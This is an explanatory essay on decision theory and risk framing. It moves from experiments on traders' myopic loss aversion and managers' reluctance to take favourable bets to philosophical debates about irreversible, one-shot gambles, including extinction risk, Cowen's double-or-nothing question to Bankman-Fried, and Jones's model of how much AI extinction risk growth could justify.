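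Over the last two trading days, traders who saw prices infrequently held 36.4% of their portfolio in the risky fund, compared with 27.4% for the others. Their average profit was 53% higher. The difference in holdings took more than a week to appear, which makes sense because the traders had to learn how the fund behaved. Years of experience made no significant difference.

The profit figure deserves less weight than the difference in holdings. Larson and colleagues had designed the fund to rise, so traders who held more of it were likely to earn more. Its average return was also 236% because of one extraordinary week. In both groups, average profit was higher than the profit of the trader at the 90th percentile, so a few very large winners account for much of the average. The traders started with a million pounds of the platform's money and received a small share of any profit, so they had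 none of their own money to lose.

Together, the two experiments suggest that professional traders don't reliably frame broadly on their own. Like students, they take more risk when someone else combines the results for them.

### Looking less often

Checking a portfolio once a quarter, as Kahneman advises, combines the results in much the same way. Early experiments supported the idea. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), Thaler, Tversky, Kahneman and Schwartz found that the investors who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least. Benartzi and Thaler found that workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks after seeing long-term returns than after seeing one-year returns. Larson and colleagues mention that Israel's largest mutual fund manager, Bank Hapoalim, switched from monthly to quarterly reports so that occasional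 falls wouldn't scare its customers.

The effect is less dependable in more realistic conditions. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?*, Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2017) found that showing people combined returns did not change how much they invested in shares. The effect from earlier experiments did not hold up when the researchers changed the pattern of returns or added a delay of several days between the choice and the result, and the delays in ordinary investing are much longer.

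A change in Israeli rules produced a different result. Regulators stopped retirement funds from displaying returns for periods shorter than twelve months. Maya Shaton found that savers then traded less and took more risk, although they could still find the shorter-term figures elsewhere. The returns people see can evidently affect their choices outside the laboratory, but the null result makes it hard to say how much an individual would gain by checking less often.

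### Managers who pay for a loss

Firms seem better placed than individuals to follow a risk policy, because they face many risky projects at once. Kahneman recounts how Thaler described a gamble to the heads of 25 divisions of a large company. Each would have an even chance of losing a large amount of the capital he controlled or earning double that amount. None of them would take it, but the chief executive, who was also in the room, wanted all of them to.

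Suppose that each of a company's 25 projects is equally likely to lose $1 million or gain $2 million, and that the results are independent. The company can expect to make $12.5 million in total, with about a 5% chance of losing money. The manager of each project faces a 50% chance of a loss.

Koller, Lovallo and Williams (2012), in *Overcoming a Bias against Risk*, found similar caution in a survey of managers. They asked the managers about a $100 million investment that would either return $400 million or lose everything. Such an investment makes money on average as long as the chance of failure is below 75%. Most managers wanted that chance to be below 20%. The managers were just as cautious when the investment was $10 million, so fear for the company's survival doesn't explain their answers.

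A manager who refuses may be acting sensibly, given how the firm treats him. Suppose a successful project would earn him a $50,000 bonus, while a failure would cost him a promotion worth $100,000. On average, the coin toss that earns the company $500,000 then costs him $25,000. Telling him to think of the bets as a bundle won't help, because his expected loss grows with each bet. And if one failure gets him fired, he won't be there for the later projects.

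Rabin and Bazerman recall the saying that nobody was ever fired for buying an IBM computer. Employees took the blame if they chose a cheaper brand and it failed, but not if they overpaid for an IBM. They argue that firms should reward people for taking bets that are good on average, even when those bets turn out badly. Their example is a $100,000 investment with a 20% chance of returning $1 million, which gains $100,000 on average. A manager who makes three such investments still has a 51% chance of losing all three, so his results are weak evidence of his judgement.

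To reward good decisions, a firm has to know what the odds looked like beforehand. Without a record of them, a reckless manager can pass off any failure as bad luck. Rabin and Bazerman also warn that incentives can encourage too much risk, for instance when employees compete and gamble to get ahead.

Changing rewards won't help if the firm splits a risk so that nobody has a reason to consider the total. Bazerman and Rabin describe an insurer that had bought cover from a second insurer for the part of any claim above $5 million. A claimant might offer to settle for $5 million when a jury would award $6 million on average. Settling would save the two insurers $1 million on average between them, but the first insurer can't lose more than $5 million at trial, so it has no reason to accept. The first insurer pays billions of dollars in claims a year, so it could easily have carried the whole risk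 itself, and would then have settled.

In another of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, a single executive makes the same mistake as their students. She first turns down a sure profit of $70 million for an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. In her next meeting, she rejects an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million because it seems too risky. If she had reversed both decisions, the firm would have had an even chance of $64 million or $80 million.

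## One-shot and irreversible bets, including extinction

Kahneman limited his advice to small, favourable bets that are independent, don't threaten a person's total wealth and aren't long shots. His chapter is about money and doesn't discuss human extinction, but philosophers and economists have since asked whether similar reasoning applies to bets that a whole society can lose only once. The answer depends largely on what goes wrong when a bet doesn't meet his three conditions.

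### Outside the three limits

Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, considers a bet with an even chance of losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2, and a person who counts losses triple. One bet is worth −0.5 to this person. Three independent bets are worth +0.75. But three bets that always win or lose together amount to one bet at triple the stakes, with an even chance of losing 3 or gaining 6. The loss counts as 9, so the bundle is worth −1.5. (Stefánsson's text gives −6, a slip that comes from not halving the 9.)

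Most real bets are only partly linked. Suppose someone makes a hundred investments in one industry, each with the payoffs and even odds of Samuelson's toss, but there is a 10% chance of a slump in which all of them fail. The expected value is still $5,000, but the chance of losing money is now about 10% instead of 1 in 2,300, and further investments in the same industry won't reduce it. The person who counts losses triple would still accept, but would value the bundle at $3,000 instead of almost $5,000.

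A policy of taking long shots can disappoint most people who follow it, even when the bets are independent and favourable. Suppose a $1 ticket has a 1 in 500 chance of paying $1,000, for an average gain of $1. A hundred tickets have an expected gain of $100, but the chance that none of them wins is about 82%. "You win a few, you lose a few" is little comfort to someone who will probably win nothing. With about 1,500 tickets, the chance of never winning falls to 5%, but the chance of losing money overall is still 20%, because a single win doesn't cover the cost of the tickets.

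The limit about total wealth matters because a person who runs out of money can't keep betting until his wins outweigh his losses. A gambler who keeps taking Samuelson's toss has to stop once he can't cover a $100 loss. Let q be the chance that he ever falls $100 below his starting point. Half the time he loses the first toss and is already there. Otherwise he is $200 ahead and would have to fall by $100 three times, so q = ½ + ½q³, which gives q ≈ 0.618. If he starts with $100, he has a 62% chance of eventually going broke. With $500 he would need five such falls, and the chance is 9%. With $1,000 it is 0.8%.

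### When one loss ends the series

Repeating Samuelson's bet makes an overall loss less likely because later wins can make up for earlier losses. But when a loss can end the series, repetition makes ruin more likely. The table compares his coin toss with a bet that carries a 1% chance of ruin each time.

| Number of bets | Chance of an overall loss on Samuelson's tosses | Chance of ruin at 1% a bet |
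|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 17% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 63% |

Someone who takes a hundred bets, each with a 1% chance of ruin, has only a 37% chance of surviving, however good the other outcomes are. A policy of accepting every such bet is therefore much more dangerous than accepting just one.

The economist Tyler Cowen put an extreme version of such a bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried had just agreed that a utilitarian should be risk neutral about social welfare, adding that he felt "very strongly" about it. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

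Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything survives is about 0.12%. The expected value is above one only because there are 1,024 Earths in the rare cases where anything survives. After 35 rounds the expected value is two Earths and the chance of survival is about 1 in 17 billion.

Bankman-Fried never explicitly said that he would play. He first asked to assume that the Earths were in separate universes, since a copy in the same universe might only occupy space that people would have settled anyway. He didn't object when Cowen assumed that he accepted the game. Cowen asked whether this would "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence. The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a coin game whose prize keeps doubling, which makes its expected value infinite even though it usually pays very little.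 Bankman-Fried replied: "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

Committing to a policy in advance doesn't help someone who cares only about expected value here. Playing one more round is 2% better on average wherever he plans to stop, but if he plans never to stop, he is certain to end with nothing. Bundling rounds also makes the game worse for a risk-averse player, although it made Samuelson's tosses better. Someone who squares probabilities, as Buchak's theory allows, values one round at 0.52 of an Earth and ten rounds at 0.0015.

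### Policies that a society can undo

Stefánsson argues that taking a long view should make governments bolder about many risky policies and more cautious about catastrophic ones. He imagines a social planner, someone who chooses policies for a whole society and is averse to risk or losses. The planner can bundle favourable policies, as Samuelson's colleague bundled tosses, if the policies are independent. Raising the top rate of tax and legalising recreational drugs might be roughly independent. Lifting Covid restrictions in preschools and in high schools would not be, because if one went badly, the other probably would too.

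Stefánsson's doubts about resolute choice also apply to planners, but laws can help by removing the tempting option. Many countries, for example, forbid their legislators to interfere with the central bank's interest rate.

Stefánsson also has an argument that doesn't depend on future choices. The planner already faces an uncertain future. Suppose total wellbeing is now 0 and the planner expects it to rise to 100 on average, with a small chance that it will fall slightly below 0. A planner who counts losses triple values this future at 99.5. Adding one gamble between losing 1 and gaining 2 raises the value to 99.85, although the gamble alone is worth −0.5. In most possible futures, losing the gamble only makes a large gain slightly smaller, so the planner doesn't count it as a loss. This works only if he measures losses from today's level. If he came to treat the expected 100 as his starting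 point, he would count those lost gambles as losses.

Both arguments assume that each possible loss is small compared with the expected total. For a policy that lasts for generations, this depends on whether people can stop it. Stefánsson supposes that legalising drugs has an even chance of harming each generation by 100 units or benefiting it by 200. For a single generation, a planner who gives losses triple weight values the policy at −50. Over five generations, success is worth 1,000. If the first generation can end a failed experiment, the loss is still 100, and the policy is worth +350. If nobody can end it, the loss is 500 and the policy is worth −250. The same policy succeeds or fails for all five generations, so they aren't independent bets.

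A policy may be hard to reverse even when the law allows it. In the 1990s, Sweden let private providers open state-funded schools and let parents choose among schools. Stefánsson reports that most experts now consider the reform harmful. Average results in international tests have fallen, the gap between strong and weak results has widened, and most Swedes want a cap on school owners' dividends. Yet the share of private schools has kept growing, and attempts to cap dividends have mostly failed. He attributes this partly to lobbying by the companies that the reform created. A planner who treats a policy as reversible should therefore ask who will profit from it and whether they could block its repeal.

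Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible loss. Stefánsson supposes that the planner expects a series of gambles between losing 1 and gaining 2, but must first decide whether to take one with an even chance of gaining 2 or going extinct. Extinction here means only that the planner can take no more gambles.

For the planner who counts losses triple, two ordinary gambles together are worth exactly 0, so refusing the extinction gamble is worth 0 when only those two lie ahead. If he accepts and wins, he has 2 units in hand and can take both ordinary gambles without risking an overall loss. That is worth 3, and he has an even chance of it, so accepting is worth 1.5 and he accepts. With a hundred ordinary gambles ahead, refusing is worth about 50, while accepting gives him an even chance of about 52, which is worth 26, so he refuses. On these assumptions he starts refusing when seven ordinary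 gambles lie ahead, and he would start with fewer if he also counted the deaths of people now alive.

This reasoning depends on the future being good. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) discusses a paper in which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that strong risk aversion can instead favour extinction. Suppose that survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100. Its expected value is +20, compared with 0 for extinction. But someone who squares the probability of the better outcome values survival at −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, which is worse than extinction. Buchak thinks that people should be very cautious when their choices mainly affect future generations, whose attitudes to risk they don't know. Pettigrew extended this idea and showed that, in a simplified model with apparently reasonable numbers,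 it would lead someone who wants to maximise total welfare to support voluntary human extinction.

Mogensen replies that respecting other people's attitudes to risk means asking how good the gamble is for each of them. The gamble has no such value for people who will exist only if humanity survives, because they have no life to assess if humanity goes extinct. This weakens one reason for extreme caution on behalf of future people, though a planner could still be that cautious for his own reasons.

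### Where the long run is not long enough

Even someone who expects to face many other choices may be so averse to risk that a lifetime of them wouldn't overcome the aversion. In the blindness example, Wilkinson calculates that a donor who squares probabilities should switch from the certain cure to the 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people if they face the choice at least 11 times. That number can't be right, because after 11 gambles there is still a 90% chance of having cured nobody. The donor would need about 320,000 repetitions, because the gamble cures only 1% more people on average and its outcomes vary widely. The exception is therefore considerably stronger than Wilkinson thought.

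A bet can also be too large for the other bets to make it acceptable. Someone with the same attitude to risk, who already faces a hundred of Samuelson's tosses, will accept an extra toss at the usual stakes or at ten times those stakes. He will refuse it above about 17 times the stakes, where he could lose $1,700 or win $3,400. More background tosses would raise this threshold, but he would always refuse some larger bet. Wilkinson mentions Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Katharine McCormick's decision to fund research on the contraceptive pill as choices of a size that most people never face twice.

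A person near the end of life has few choices left, and one who can't commit to a plan must judge the last choice by itself. An elderly philanthropist deciding where to leave a fortune may therefore reasonably prefer the safer charity. This exception disappears with resolute choice, because the last choice is still part of a plan that began decades earlier.

### Small dangers taken often

So far, broad framing has mostly made people bolder, but it should make them more cautious about small chances of disaster, which are easy to dismiss one at a time. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If 100 nuclear reactors each had 1,000 components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, the engineers would run that risk a million times in ten days. If the failures were independent,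 the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 63%.

Parfit accepts that it may be irrational to consider a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But he says people should consider such a chance when it could affect a great many people or when they will take it very many times, because the large number roughly cancels out the small probability.

"Ignore risks below one in a million" is a risk policy, but a bad one for reactor designers. A better policy would start from the total risk across all projects. If a regulator expects to approve 1,000 projects and wants to keep the overall chance of catastrophe below 1%, the average project can carry a risk of only about 1 in 100,000. A risk of 1 in 1,000 might look acceptable for a single project, but across all 1,000 it would mean a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

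### A choice that comes once

When a choice is unique and far outweighs everything that follows, its outcome can't average out with those of later gambles, so a person's attitude to risk matters more. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept for the economic growth that advanced AI might bring, and shows that the answer depends heavily on attitude to risk.

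Jones gives death a utility of 0. He estimates that a year of life is worth about six times average annual consumption, based on how much Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying. He then compares people with different risk-aversion coefficients, which measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them.

With a coefficient of 1, utility is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, where today's average consumption is 1. A 55-fold increase in consumption raises utility from 6 to 10. A two-in-three chance of 10 has an expected utility of about 6.7, so Jones's planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to get that increase. With a coefficient of 2, utility is 7 minus 1 divided by consumption, which is still 6 today but can never exceed 7. The same gamble then has an expected utility of about 4.7, so the planner refuses it.

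Even the bolder planner's answer depends heavily on the assumed risk of extinction. It is based on AI bringing 10% growth a year at a 1% annual risk. If the annual risk were 2%, that planner would not use the AI at all.

In a second model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the technology. Growth then rises from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption becomes infinite immediately. Jones also considers a case in which AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

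| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the infinite case with a coefficient of 2, if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the gain in utility is from 6 to 7, which justifies a risk of at most 1 in 7. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%. Longer lives make a much greater difference because the value of extra years doesn't level off the way the value of extra consumption does.

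Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates don't change. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because the benefit of longer lives also reaches many more generations. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower all of these figures.

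A society may also be able to reduce the risk before taking it. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce this risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if one gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

### Expected value without repetition

Some philosophers think that expected value should govern even a choice that nobody will ever repeat. They can't appeal to the long run, so their best argument is about single exchanges. Suppose you hold a ticket that will save 1,000 lives with a probability of 99.9%, and you can exchange it for one that will save 10,000 with a probability of 99.8%. If you refuse, you will save almost 9,000 fewer lives on average, in return for a very slightly lower chance of saving nobody. Now suppose you can keep making such exchanges,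 each time for ten times as many lives and a probability 0.1% lower than before. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument concludes that another exchange seems clearly better, no matter how many you have already made.

The trouble is that after 10,000 exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 22,000. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if it always favors making another exchange. Applied to years of happy life, the same reasoning would favor a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast lifespan over another hundred years for certain. They call a theory timid if, at some point, no improvement in the prize can make up for a slightly lower probability of getting it.

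Timidity is reasonable about consumption. With Jones's coefficient of 2, someone who consumed 150 times today's average would refuse a 0.1% risk of death for any amount of further wealth. Timidity is much harder to defend about lives, because the ten-thousandth person saved has as much to lose as the first. An opponent of expected value therefore has to explain why saving vastly more people would at some point stop justifying a tiny extra risk.

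Risk aversion alone doesn't provide that explanation. Someone who squares probabilities refuses the first round of Cowen's game but accepts every ticket exchange, because a tenfold gain easily outweighs a 0.1% fall in probability, even after squaring. To stop exchanging tickets, this person would also have to limit how good any outcome can be.
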